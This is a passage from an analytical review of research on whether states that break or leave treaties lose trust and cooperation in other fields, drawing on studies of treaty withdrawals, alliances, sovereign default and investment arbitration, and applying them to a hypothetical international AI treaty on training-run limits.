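Some scholars of military crises doubted that governments use past conduct in this way. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer drew on research in social psychology suggesting that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character, and conduct they like by its circumstances. Only an explanation based on character can create a reputation. A government welcomes an adversary's retreat, so it attributes the retreat to the situation and doesn't expect the adversary to retreat next time.

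In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and confrontations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's earlier retreats to predict what it would do. They looked at the opponent's power and its stake in the current crisis.

Both books are about resolve, and the wider debate has since moved away from them. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* treats a recent wave of books as an important step towards a consensus that reputation matters.

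Mercer's psychological theory suggests that a state that breaks a treaty will get a bad reputation, because the injured power dislikes what the inspectors found and so will blame the violator's character, however strong the temptation was. Blandford applies the theory this way. He accepts that when a violation has an obvious local cause, such as a recession behind an illegal tariff, other states need not expect the violator to abandon a military alliance. But he doubts that governments make such fine distinctions when they feel threatened. Unlike an investor, who can spread money over many borrowers, a state may not recover from misjudging one dangerous rival.

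If Mercer is right, the neighbour's reaction also depends on which state it sides with. A friend of the violator that is pleased to see it ahead in AI would blame the breach on circumstances, while a friend of the injured power would blame it on the violator's character.

Press also raises an objection that applies to Downs and Jones. If past conduct matters only in nearly identical cases, a government would almost never keep a commitment to protect its credibility, because such cases hardly ever occur. Downs and Jones can answer that past conduct matters when a state faces similar pressures, which can arise in quite different agreements.

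*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, similarly argues that even a leader's domestic decisions can change what foreigners expect of that leader in an international crisis. It argues that the effect is larger when the potential losses resemble those in a crisis and when the domestic issue is prominent compared with foreign policy. If treaties work the same way, a trade ministry might learn more from how a government behaved in a domestic dispute where it had much to lose than from how it behaved under a trade agreement that demanded little of it.

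### Changes of policy and changes of leader

Brewster suggests that a violation may reveal a change in a state's policy but nothing about its respect for law. If a Green party wins an election, the new government may be more likely to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but also more likely to keep the country's environmental treaties. In such a case, a violation in one field raises trust in another. Similarly, a government that broke an AI treaty because it wanted technological independence might become a less dependable partner in the chip trade but no less dependable on fisheries.

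Even if distrust spreads, leaders may have left office before it harms their country. Brewster adds that leaders' concern for their country's reputation varies. An American president may care more in the first year of a term than in a re-election year, and a secure dictator may care more than one who faces a revolt. Political parties outlast their leaders, but they also have to win the next election. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002, so he had little reason to plan as if he would stay that long.

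Brewster points out that when a reputation belongs to the state and outlives its leaders, no single leader can do much to change it. So even a lasting reputation may predict what the country will do without influencing the decision.

Blandford has a fair reply to the claim that a new government isn't judged by its predecessor's record. He notes that in several of the states the West finds most threatening, namely China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, essentially the same people have made the decisions for a long time. He also argues that foreigners can't see clearly enough into another country's politics to trust a new government before it has shown that it complies. These points are a weaker answer to the objection about short horizons, because an elected leader who is about to leave office won't have to win back the trust.

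### Guzman's reply

Guzman argues that reputation would still matter if Downs and Jones were right that a state has separate reputations in different fields. Suppose the United States has one reputation for trade and another for the environment, and hopes to make many more trade agreements but few environmental ones. Only its conduct in trade would affect its trade reputation, so each trade decision would matter more than if partners judged the country on everything it did. Separate reputations would therefore give it a stronger incentive to comply with trade agreements and a weaker incentive to comply with environmental ones.

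The reply is sound only where a state wants further agreements in the same field. Brewster argues that a government that loses trust only on human rights can still join trade agreements and security treaties, so it has little to fear. She adds that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties.

A separate reputation for keeping AI agreements would be worth most if the powers expected to negotiate many of them in succession, each depending on trust built under the last. If both sides went back to racing, there might be no new AI agreements for years, so a state would have less to lose by damaging that reputation.

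Brewster's complaint that Guzman's theory can fit very different outcomes also applies more widely. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) objects that the current approach in international law uses reputation as an error term, the part of a statistical model that absorbs whatever the rest leaves unexplained. A scholar can say that a state valued its reputation if it complies against its immediate interests, and that it valued something else more if it violates. Downs and Jones are less open to this complaint than Guzman because they say which agreements should suffer. Testing their theory still requires measuring how similar the pressures on two treaties are and how much the violator values each.

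### Danger instead of unreliability

So far, the question has been whether a neighbour can still believe the violator's promises. Blandford also counts hostile alliances and faster arming among the harmful consequences of a violation, but these come from fear. He starts from the work of Stephen Walt, an international-relations scholar who argues that states join forces against whichever state threatens them most. Walt says the threat depends on a state's total power, how near it is, its capacity to attack, and whether it seems to intend to.

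Intentions are the hardest of these to observe. Blandford therefore describes a violation as a "focal point", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a conspicuous clue that lets people coordinate. In Schelling's example, a bystander starts directing traffic at a jammed crossroads. He has no authority, but drivers follow his signals because each expects the others to. Similarly, when several states are each uneasy about a rival, a treaty limit can give them a common moment to act.

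Blandford illustrates the need for a clear line with a 1907 memorandum by the British diplomat Eyre Crowe. Crowe was trying to work out whether Germany wanted to dominate Europe or only to expand its trade, and he wanted Britain to make the difference between acceptable and unacceptable expansion as plain as possible. Blandford thinks the line European diplomats drew was too vague to restrain Germany. A numerical limit on training runs would be much clearer.

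Guzman expects other considerations to outweigh the influence of law more often in national security than in trade, because the stakes are higher. Blandford replies that high stakes also make a violation more frightening, and so more harmful to the violator.

Both could be right in the case of the exceptional prize. When almost any state would have cheated, the neighbour learns very little about the violator's character and can sensibly go on trusting its promises about tariffs. But it also learns that the violator has secretly carried out a training run far above the limit, which raises its estimate of that possibility from, say, 5 percent to nearly 100 percent. The neighbour might sign the trade agreement and, in the same month, join a defence pact with the injured power and close its airspace to the violator's military aircraft.

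The test that Downs and Jones propose would correctly classify these steps as defensive, but it would not show whether the neighbour was acting out of distrust or fear, because a frightened state also protects itself where it is vulnerable. Agreements that depend on the violator's word but create no danger are a better guide. If the neighbour keeps the tariff agreement on its old terms while it arms, it probably still believes what the violator says about trade. Whether the neighbour feels distrust or fear also affects how long the damage lasts. If the violator met its trade obligations on time for ten years, that would help to restore trust, but the neighbour would still fear a powerful AI system for as long as the violator had it.

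Blandford's evidence consists of historical episodes, and in most of them the effect of breaking a rule is hard to separate from the effect of the act itself. He says a lawful use of force generally alarms other states much less than an unlawful one, but accepts that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 would have worried some states even if it had been legal.

Some frightened states side with the stronger power instead of resisting it, although Walt found that resistance has historically been far more common. But the neighbours of a state with a decisive advantage in AI might side with it if they concluded that resistance was hopeless.

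Blandford also recognises that violations become a poor guide to danger once states stop taking an agreement seriously, as happened with the Treaty of Versailles before the Second World War. If the members of an AI treaty already suspected each other of cheating, discovering one hidden data centre might not unite them against the state responsible.

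## Do states that leave treaties or abandon allies get fewer new agreements?

To test how governments react to treaty violations that didn't harm them, researchers need a list of violators, which is hard to compile because states rarely disclose that they are cheating. Formal withdrawals are easier to track because states give notice when they leave a treaty, and the United Nations publishes a register of these notices. In *Damaged Relations* (2023), the political scientist Averell Schmidt used the register to measure what happens to states that leave.

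The data cover 2,579 treaties with three or more members, from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew from them 1,430 times. Many of the withdrawals were friendly, as when members left GATT because the World Trade Organization was replacing it. Schmidt set those aside and kept 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while the treaty still bound the others. One exit often prompts more, and members who expect this may change their behaviour early, so the main analysis uses only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in total.

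### Comparing members with non-members

Schmidt measures cooperation by counting "joins", the times a state ratifies a treaty that the leaver has already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged, which counts as four Canadian joins with the United States. Since the leaver is already in these treaties, a fall in joins means other states are holding back.

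After a state leaves a treaty, it may join fewer new ones for other reasons, such as a shortage of new treaties to sign. Schmidt therefore compares the members of the abandoned treaty with states that never belonged to it. In his example, there are seven states, A to G, and C leaves a treaty whose other members are A and B.

| | Joins per state before the exit | Joins per state after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
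| Members (A, B) | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | −1 |
| Non-members (D, E, F, G) | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | −0.5 |

The non-members each joined half a treaty fewer, and the members would presumably have had the same drop if C had stayed. The exit therefore accounts for the other half of the members' drop. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

The comparison depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To make that more plausible, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had joined the leaver in new agreements about as often over the previous four years, traded with it about as much, and resembled the member in power and type of government. He also repeated the analysis with a false exit date two years before the real one. If a new government or a shift in power had already been damaging relations, states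 should have been joining the leaver less often by then, but in the main analysis they were not.

Over the seven years starting with the exit, the rate at which members joined treaties with the leaver fell by an average of 7.9 percent relative to the rate for the matched non-members. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8 percent after four years. An average treaty has about 25 members, and each joined 2.1 treaties with the leaver in the year before the exit. At that rate, they would have made 368 ratifications in seven years, so a 7.9 percent drop means about 29 fewer ratifications, or roughly one treaty per member. Ten years after the exit, members were still joining treaties with the leaver at a lower rate than before it.

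The size of the effect depends on the method. Schmidt's matched estimate is a drop of 7.9 percent, but his simpler regressions without matching give a drop of 2 to 3.4 percent, less than half as much. He prefers the matched estimate because the simpler method can be biased when exits are repeated and spread over many years. The simpler calculations are still reasonable, so 7.9 percent is not the only plausible estimate of the penalty.

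### The states that did not react

Non-members dealt with the leaver as before, which is the most important result for the idea of a general reputation. The 7.9 percent figure doesn't show this, because it is a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts any change common to both groups. If every state had trusted the leaver 5 percent less, that loss would have cancelled out.

Schmidt therefore looked separately at how non-members behaved before and after each exit. Their joins rose by about 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Over the first six years, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percent to a rise of about 2.4 percent. He warns against reading much into this because there is no third group to compare the non-members with. Still, a large loss of trust among non-members should have been visible, though a loss of 1 percent might not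 have been. The ripple effects Guzman describes, which shrink with distance, could be that small.

There are two weak hints that non-members join fewer new treaties with a state that leaves one. When a major power left a treaty, non-members seem to have joined slightly fewer treaties with it afterward, though Schmidt mentions this only to show that non-members could have reduced their cooperation if they had wanted to. He also found some sign that, after exits from economic and security treaties, non-members joined slightly fewer treaties on other subjects with the leaver, but only when he followed them for ten years. Both hints are relevant to an AI treaty because a violator would probably be a major power breaking a security treaty.

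### Which exits spread to other fields

Schmidt divided the treaties into two groups by who is harmed when a member leaves. The first group is economic and security treaties, where leaving can hurt the remaining members directly because the departing state can raise its tariffs or build weapons while they are still bound. The second group is environmental and human rights treaties. Leaving an environmental treaty causes slower harm that falls on members and non-members alike, and leaving a human rights treaty mostly harms the state's own people.

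Leaving an economic or security treaty led other members to join the leaver in fewer treaties of that kind, and so did leaving an environmental or human rights treaty. After exits from economic and security treaties, members also joined the leaver in noticeably fewer environmental and human rights treaties. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that decline seems to have begun before the exit, so the exit may not have caused it. Downs and Jones had argued that breaking trade and security agreements should have wider consequences, which is much the same pattern. As far as Schmidt knew, this was the first statistical evidence that ending a commitment in one field costs a state cooperation in another.

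The evidence for spillover is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop, because some treaties belong to both the economic and security group and the environmental and human rights group. The UN tags treaties by subject, and a treaty can have several tags. Schmidt counts the tag "Mining" as both economic and environmental, so a state that left a mining treaty could appear to suffer spillover when members were only avoiding other mining treaties with it. When he dropped the treaties that belonged to both groups, 77 economic and security exits and 60 environmental and human rights exits remained. The economic and security exits still showed spillover, but less of it.

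The grouping also hides some of the spillover that matters most for an AI treaty. Schmidt puts security and economics in the same group, so if a state leaves an arms treaty and its partners then avoid trade agreements with it, this counts as an effect within one group.

Members reacted more strongly when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. They also reacted more strongly to exits from the founding charters of international organisations and from treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, who handles the most prominent treaties. Schmidt attributes these differences to publicity, and argues that a prominent exit draws members into a public quarrel, which makes it harder for them to carry on as before.

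For treaties with fewer than 19 members, he found no statistically significant effect. The AI treaty in the running example has only two parties, far fewer than the treaties in which exits clearly did damage. If 60 states had joined it, this evidence suggests that each of the other 59 would be somewhat less inclined to enter other treaties with the violator.

### Damaged relations or reputation?

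Any foreign ministry can find out that a state has left a treaty. Schmidt argues that if leaving showed a state to be unreliable, members and non-members would both learn this and pull back. Since only members did, he concludes that reputation cannot be the main cause. He proposes instead that members react to their own experience. The departing state ended a commitment it had with them, they had to defend the treaty in public, and they bear whatever harm follows. Non-members have no such experience. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the prime minister of Australia, which was not a party to it, expressed regret but pointed out that President Trump had long promised to leave.

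One objection is that non-members may not have noticed the exit. Schmidt replies that the gap between members and non-members would then be widest for small, obscure treaties, but it is widest for large ones. Another objection is that non-members may have had too little to do with the leaver to have anything to cut. But the results hardly changed when he excluded states that had joined the leaver fewer than four times in the four years before the exit.

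Schmidt's results count against a single reputation that all states share, but they fit the version of reputation that Downs and Jones defend about as well as they fit damaged relations. On Downs and Jones's account, a state has a separate reputation with each partner, based on how much it seems to value its commitments to that partner. Leaving a treaty is better evidence of this for the other members than for non-members, who learn only how the state treats someone else. Members would then pull back because they had revised their expectations, even if they felt no anger or hurt.

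Other scholars cite Schmidt as showing that states that leave treaties develop a reputation for inconsistency (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*).

Another possibility is that members are punishing the leaver. They are the states it injured, so retaliation would also reduce their cooperation with it while uninjured states did nothing. But refusing to ratify a multilateral treaty is a poor way to punish one state. A government that stays out of a fisheries convention because the leaver is in it also gives up cooperation with everyone else in the convention. For the same reason, a government could trust the leaver much less and still ratify. Counting the treaties states join may therefore miss a lot of lost trust, whatever its cause.

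Schmidt's data also leave out bilateral agreements, because the register usually does not show which side ended one. The trade agreement between the violator and its neighbour would therefore not appear. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report a study by Bakaki and Böhmelt (2023), which found that states that left an economic organisation were less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement in the following year. Both the exit and the effect were economic, so the finding is little evidence of spillover into other areas, but it suggests that leaving has consequences Schmidt did not count.

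Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that withdrawing from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform it, but also damages relations, which hinders negotiations on other subjects. In his account, some of the damage therefore comes before any treaty is ready to ratify. Studies that count missing ratifications would not capture treaties that negotiators never finished.

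### France in 1966

Because so few states left security treaties, Schmidt studied one exit in detail. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was withdrawing from NATO's military arrangements, though it remained in the alliance. The arrangements included what Schmidt treats as NATO's status of forces agreement, the treaty that governs allied troops stationed in one another's countries. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that moving American forces out would cost between $175 million and $275 million.

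The allies had expected France to leave. De Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would leave NATO if he governed France, and in 1959 he took the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command. The allies began preparing for a French exit in the summer of 1965. President Lyndon Johnson wanted no quarrel with France, and on 2 March 1966 the State Department told American diplomats to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation".

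His officials were angry anyway. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave included the dead in military cemeteries. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, said de Gaulle had repudiated a solemn agreement. In April, senior American officials decided to press West Germany to offer terms for keeping French troops on German soil that France would not accept. The German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, welcomed the idea and compared de Gaulle's conduct to Hitler's at the time of the Munich crisis.

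States outside the alliance reacted differently. Schmidt found no statement by a Japanese official in any of the 46 articles mentioning France and NATO that *The Japan Times* ran in March and April 1966. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

Ratifications showed the same split between NATO members and other states. In the five years before France's exit, the two groups had followed similar trends in joining treaties with France. NATO members fell behind from 1966 and stayed behind until de Gaulle died in 1970. By 1972 they had returned to their earlier level.

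The diplomatic record supports Schmidt's claim that allies felt wronged and acted on it, but it is weaker evidence that onlookers learned nothing from France's exit. De Gaulle had been signalling it for eight years, so by 1966 it could hardly have changed anyone's view of him. The lack of official comment in one newspaper over two months doesn't show what the Japanese government thought. The Soviet Union had good reason to welcome a split among its rivals, whether or not it thought France was reliable.

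The allies also acted partly out of opportunism. Britain used France's isolation to revive its application to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used it to help complete a round of GATT trade negotiations. A violator's partners may therefore leave it out of agreements because its absence suits them, even if they trust it as much as before.

Schmidt suggests that France recovered because its allies blamed de Gaulle personally and expected France to come back once he had gone. That would fit Brewster's argument that damage fades quickly when partners blame a leader. But across all the exits Schmidt studied, the drop in joins was about the same whether or not the leaver changed leaders in the following six years. He concludes that France may be an exception, since few leaders dominate their country's foreign policy as de Gaulle did. A state could recover as France did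 if its partners blame the violation on one dominant leader, but the wider evidence gives it little reason to count on that.

### Lawful exits and missing violations

Only two of the 222 exits in Schmidt's register broke the treaty's terms, both by giving too little notice. Britain gave four days instead of the required three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China gave none instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The register does not include states that stopped complying without saying so or cheated in secret.

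Schmidt thinks these gaps make his estimates too low, because he has left out the conduct that would anger members most. That is a fair inference about members. The gaps matter more for non-members, because a state that gives proper notice under a clause everyone accepted has, in a narrow sense, kept its word. Some governments may choose exit over cheating for that reason. Non-members who did not react to lawful exits might still be alarmed by a hidden data centre, which is evidence that the violator lies about its commitments. Their lack of reaction in Schmidt's data is therefore only weak evidence against Guzman's claim, which is about broken promises.

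Also, only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic treaties, 77 from human rights treaties and 39 from environmental treaties, with some treaties counted more than once. The finding about "economic and security" exits is therefore in practice about economic ones.

The effect was strongest after the Cold War and weaker between 1962 and 1991. Only 25 of the exits took place before 1962, too few for a precise estimate. The simpler regressions show no clear effect before 1980. Schmidt suspects that relations between the great powers in those decades contributed to this pattern, but leaves the question open. If competition over AI divided the world into two camps again, the Cold War figures might be a better guide than the later ones, because states in either camp may have little choice about whom to cooperate with.

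A much larger wave of exits is now under way. On 7 January 2026, an American presidential memorandum announced withdrawal from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties (Zelinsky 2026). Zelinsky expects serious harm to the country's economic and security interests. Schmidt's data end in 2010, and his seven-year window for these exits would run to the end of 2032. His method may also be hard to apply here, because almost every state probably belongs to something the United States is leaving, which may leave few non-members for comparison.

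### Broken alliances

Research on military alliances fills part of the gap, because it covers broken promises about security. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time when a war triggered them. Violations are therefore unusual enough for other governments to learn something about the state that commits one.

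Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that two states were less likely to form an alliance if one of their current leaders had previously violated one. A leader's record also affected the country's involvement in military disputes. Gibler studied alliances because earlier research on reputation in military crises had a selection problem. Leaders choose which crises to enter, partly based on the reputations that the researcher is trying to measure. An alliance puts a promise on record, and later events show whether the state kept it.

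*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi and colleagues, 2012) studies the reputations of states instead of leaders, using alliance data from 1816 to 2000. In its model, a government looks at how a potential ally has treated states similar to its own, and violations count for less as time passes. States with a record of upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to gain new alliances. Unlike Schmidt, Crescenzi and colleagues found that governments learn from what happened to others, at least when they choose military allies.

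Many violators have found new allies, which challenges both studies. In *Previous commitments & future promises*, Kimball and Alatassi (2009) examined 60 states with alliances that had ended before 1950. Of the 18 states that had violated an alliance, 17 formed another one after 1949, compared with only 31 of the 42 that had not. Kimball and Alatassi conclude that violating an alliance is no hurdle to future cooperation.

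The count shows that a violation almost never shuts a state out of alliances permanently, but it does not contradict Gibler. He claimed that violators were less likely to form alliances while the same leader was in power, and a state could still ally again within the next half-century under different leaders. States that break alliances also often form many of them.

In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that some violations do little harm to a state's reputation because they don't help observers tell reliable allies from unreliable ones. When many states are abandoning their alliances at once, even a reliable state might do so, and observers learn little. A violation suggests a state is unreliable when hardly any others are abandoning theirs. Guzman's model of temptation has the same logic, and in the case of alliances there are data to test it.

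Each state's unreliability score weights every violation by how rare violations were at the time. Mali and Malta each violated one alliance, but Mali scored 6 for a violation in 1960 and Malta scored 81 for one in 1987. Germany's fourth violation, in 1941, brought its score to 86, and France's fourth, in 1966, brought its score to 113, the highest of any state.

Across 4,794 observations, each covering one state in one year, a higher score predicted a lower chance of gaining an alliance. A simple count of violations was a weak predictor, and it was not a reliable one once LeVeck and Narang accounted for the time since the state last gained an alliance. Each point on the score reduced the odds of a new alliance in a given year by roughly 1 percent. That amounts to a reduction of 3 to 9 percent for a score like Mali's and about 33 to 70 percent for one like Malta's.

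This is some of the best evidence that observers take temptation into account, and it supports the worry that violating an AI treaty might do little damage to a state's credibility if everyone thought the prize was irresistible. Another possible explanation is that years in which many alliances collapse, such as the late 1930s, are also years in which frightened governments need allies badly and cannot be choosy. The models adjust for the number of alliances in a region and, in a smaller sample, for outside threats. In that smaller sample, the link between the score and new alliances weakened, and in one version it disappeared.

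The damage also fades. In *How International Reputation Matters*, the estimated chance of gaining an alliance falls immediately after a violation and then rises for about 15 years. Power also matters. With other factors held equal, a major power's odds of gaining an alliance were at least three times those of another state, an advantage that may offset even a score like France's.

### Worse terms instead of no deal

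A government that doubts a state can also sign with it on stricter terms, or bring it into a large alliance where other members could still help if that state did not. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare a government choosing allies with an investor, who can hold some risky bonds as long as a single default would not be ruinous.

Narang and LeVeck used a list of 71 violations, which ended about a quarter of the 272 alliances they considered between 1919 and 1989. They looked at 602 cases in which a state gained a new offensive or defensive alliance. For each past violation, the new alliance was about 4 percent more likely to be multilateral than bilateral. Unreliable members also tended to bring more military power to their alliances, and states with unreliable partners signed more alliances as a hedge. Narang and LeVeck also cite Michaela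 Mattes (2012), who found that states that ally with a past violator write more precise treaties, tie them to other issues and build more joint military institutions.

If governments behave this way outside military affairs, Schmidt's measure could miss a loss of trust, because it counts only multilateral treaties. A non-member that trusted a leaver less might avoid bilateral deals with it and prefer multilateral ones, and Schmidt's count would then stay level or even rise. The neighbour in the AI example could respond to the hidden data centre by proposing a regional trade agreement instead of a bilateral one. The violator would still get an agreement, but it would probably have less influence over the terms.

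In the alliance studies, the effect of a violation is hard to separate from the effect of whatever caused it. According to Kimball and Alatassi, Leeds and Savun (2007) found that a change in a member's military power raised the risk of an opportunistic violation by 152 percent, and that a new alliance with an outside partner raised it by 128 percent. A state that has just become much stronger, or has gained a better ally, may form fewer alliances afterwards because it needs fewer. None of these studies has an equivalent of Schmidt's comparison between members and non-members, which at least shows who changed their behaviour and when.

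These studies also cover only security. Abandoning an ally makes it harder to find another one, or makes the terms worse, but counting alliances cannot show whether the state then finds it harder to borrow money or sign a fisheries treaty. By Blandford's reasoning, the count also misses rivals that arm faster and favours that partners quietly stop doing. Leeds and Savun did find that alliances tied to non-military cooperation tended to last longer. Governments may keep such alliances because they fear losing the trade or aid that goes with them, or close friends may simply cooperate on more things and also stay allies.

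## Does breaking economic promises cost a state in other fields?

Loans, trade and foreign investment are measured in money, so their records can show how much a state loses by breaking a promise. Counts of alliances and ratifications show only how often partners sign. Most research on economic promises is about whether a government that breaks one finds it harder to make the same kind again. A few studies trace the damage from lending to trade, a closely related field, and one links lending to environmental treaties.

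### How lenders judge a default

The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), using archives in nine countries. In his theory, investors don't know how strongly a government prefers to repay, so they judge it by its conduct and the conditions it faced. A "stalwart" repays even in hard times, a "fair-weather" borrower repays only in good times, and a "lemon" defaults even when it could easily pay.

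Suppose investors give a new borrower a 40 percent chance of being a stalwart, 40 percent of being a fair-weather and 20 percent of being a lemon. They then put the chance of repayment at 80 percent in a good year and 40 percent in a bad one. A default in a bad year rules out only the stalwart, so the chance of repayment in a good year falls from 80 to 67 percent. A default in a good year shows that the borrower is a lemon, and that chance falls to zero. If the borrower pays in a bad year, it must be a stalwart, and investors will expect it to pay in any year.

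Tomz found that investors reasoned much like this. They were wary of first-time borrowers and relaxed as a borrower built up a record. They changed their minds most when a government surprised them. Argentina, for example, improved its standing in the 1930s by continuing to pay its foreign bondholders when most of Latin America had stopped.

The damage Tomz describes comes from distrust, because lenders judged from a default how likely a state was to repay in future, and they made allowance for hard times. But he measured it among lenders, so it is evidence of a reputation within one field. The allowance for hard times also supports the idea that observers discount a violation when almost anyone would have committed it. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, whose 1989 study Rose (2002) quotes in *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts*, found that lenders left most defaulters unpunished, and that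 the few countries they did punish had defaulted in isolation before 1918.

Tomz also found that creditors had not generally forced borrowers to repay by threatening war, restricting trade or agreeing among themselves to refuse new loans. He argues that Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 more because of injuries to their citizens and damage to their property than because of unpaid bonds, although the blockade is famous as an apparent case of debt collection by force. He also disagrees with historians who thought that Argentina paid its debts in the 1930s because it feared losing the British market for its beef. Argentina paid American bondholders too, he points out, although the United States had much less power over its trade.

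Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, examined the classical gold standard era before the First World War, using data on nearly 9,000 pairs of trading countries. They agree with Tomz that trade between defaulters and their creditors did not generally fall, but they allow force a larger role. They use the term "supersanctions" for cases in which outsiders put military pressure on a defaulter or took control of its finances. Eberhardt, in *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, compared rival explanations of default in developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015, and found that reputation explained much more than punishment did.

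### Why trade falls after a default

Trade falls after a default, which is odd if creditors seldom restrict it on purpose. The economist Andrew Rose made the best-known estimate of the drop. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. His data cover 217 countries and territories from 1948 to 1997.

Few governments simply refuse to repay other governments. They usually renegotiate their debts through the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, so Rose used the dates of its deals to mark defaults. He counted only deals on "classic" terms, which postpone payment but aim to preserve the value of the debt. There were 163 of these by 1997.

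Rose compared each pair of countries with itself over time and found that after a debt renegotiation, trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8 percent lower than the model would otherwise predict. It stayed that low for about fifteen years. Different statistical methods gave estimates of 7 and 9 percent. Compared with other pairs, those that had renegotiated a debt traded slightly more, perhaps because governments lend to the countries they trade with.

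Over fifteen years, the losses add up to a little more than one year's trade. A debtor that would have traded $10 billion a year with its creditors loses $800 million of that each year, or $12 billion in all. The harm to the debtor is smaller, because it can sell some of the goods elsewhere or use the resources for something else. If it lost 20 cents of benefit for each dollar of lost trade, the harm would be $160 million a year, or about $1.3 billion over the fifteen years at a discount factor of 0.9.

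Rose considered two possible reasons for the fall in trade. Creditor governments might restrict trade to deter the next default, or banks might cut the short-term credit that pays for goods in transit. He knew of no creditor country that had imposed formal legal sanctions over a default, and the Paris Club leaves short-term debt out of its deals to protect the debtor's trade. He still leaned towards punishment as the explanation, because trade with countries that were not creditors fell less and recovered within two to five years. If a loss of credit were the cause, he reasoned, trade with all countries should have fallen equally.

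Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, made this comparison their main test. If trade sanctions cause the decline, a defaulter's trade should fall more with its creditors than with other countries. They found that it doesn't. They also found little evidence that a wider group of major creditors was punishing defaulters together. Their test deserves more weight than Rose's results for non-creditors, because it was designed for this question and Rose had warned that those results changed with the method and the number of years he included.

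The small size of the loss also makes coercion an unlikely explanation. Yoon and Yotov estimate that sanctions cut trade between the countries that impose them and their targets by 58 percent. A government could punish a defaulter less openly and reduce trade by less, but an 8 percent loss looks more like the effect of costlier credit than of an attempt to force repayment.

Ruling out coercion doesn't prove that distrust caused the fall in trade. If every country thought the defaulter less reliable, its trade would fall with creditors and non-creditors, but a recession would have the same effect. Rose allowed for the size of each economy and for programmes of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments struggling to pay their foreign bills. He also found no fall in trade in the year or two before a deal, which is evidence against a slump already being under way. But a crisis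 could still cause the default and the loss of trade at the same time.

To deal with this, Rose predicted renegotiations from government deficits, inflation and the balance of payments, and used the predictions in place of the actual deals. He still found a loss of trade, though he calls the predictors poor because they gave imprecise estimates. A more serious problem is that the method works only if the predictors affect trade solely through default, and high inflation can easily disrupt trade without a default.

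The most likely explanation is therefore a mix of economic trouble and scarcer credit. The scarcer credit may partly reflect distrust, since a bank that finances a shipment has reason to worry that a government short of dollars will stop its companies from sending any abroad. A state that hides a data centre has no such shortage, and its importers can pay as easily as before, so eight percent is probably too high an estimate of how much distrust alone would reduce its trade.

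### Being sued and losing

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly. Most of these treaties let an investor who feels cheated take the host government to international arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Researchers therefore have a public list of alleged violations, with verdicts on many of them, which is rare in research on treaties.

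*Contingent Credibility* (Allee and Peinhardt 2011) studied countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1984 to 2007. Governments that signed investment treaties attracted more foreign direct investment, such as factories and mines owned by foreign companies, but only if no investor took them to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes. A government lost investment when an investor brought a case against it, and lost more if it was defeated.

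Investment falls further when a country loses the case, which suggests that investors pay attention to the verdict. But investment will also fall in a country that is becoming hostile to business, even if nobody sues it, and such a country will probably be sued and lose more often. Figures for total investment can't separate the effect of this hostility from the effect of distrust in the country's treaties.

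Aisbett, Busse and Nunnenkamp (2016), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties Do Work; Until They Don't*, got closer to an answer by looking at where the lost investment would have come from. They tracked investment from 39 countries into 83 poorer ones between 1980 and 2010, and separated investors whose home country had a treaty with the host from those whose home country had none. If the host had simply become a worse place for business, both groups should have invested less.

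Across all investors, the first ICSID claim against a country cut investment by about 31 percent. Investment from countries without a treaty fell by an estimated 2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Investment from treaty partners fell by roughly a further 47 percent, enough to wipe out everything the treaty had added. These percentages are rough because nearly 70 percent of the observations are zeros, but the gap between the two groups is large.

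El Salvador shows the same pattern on a small scale. In April 2009 a Canadian mining company brought a claim against it. By the end of 2010, investment there by its Central American trade-agreement partners was slightly lower than two years earlier, while investment by Mexico and Panama, which were outside the agreement, had grown by more than 40 percent. But the country's ranking for the rule of law had been falling since 2005, so a claim can result from a wider decline as well as cause a loss of investment.

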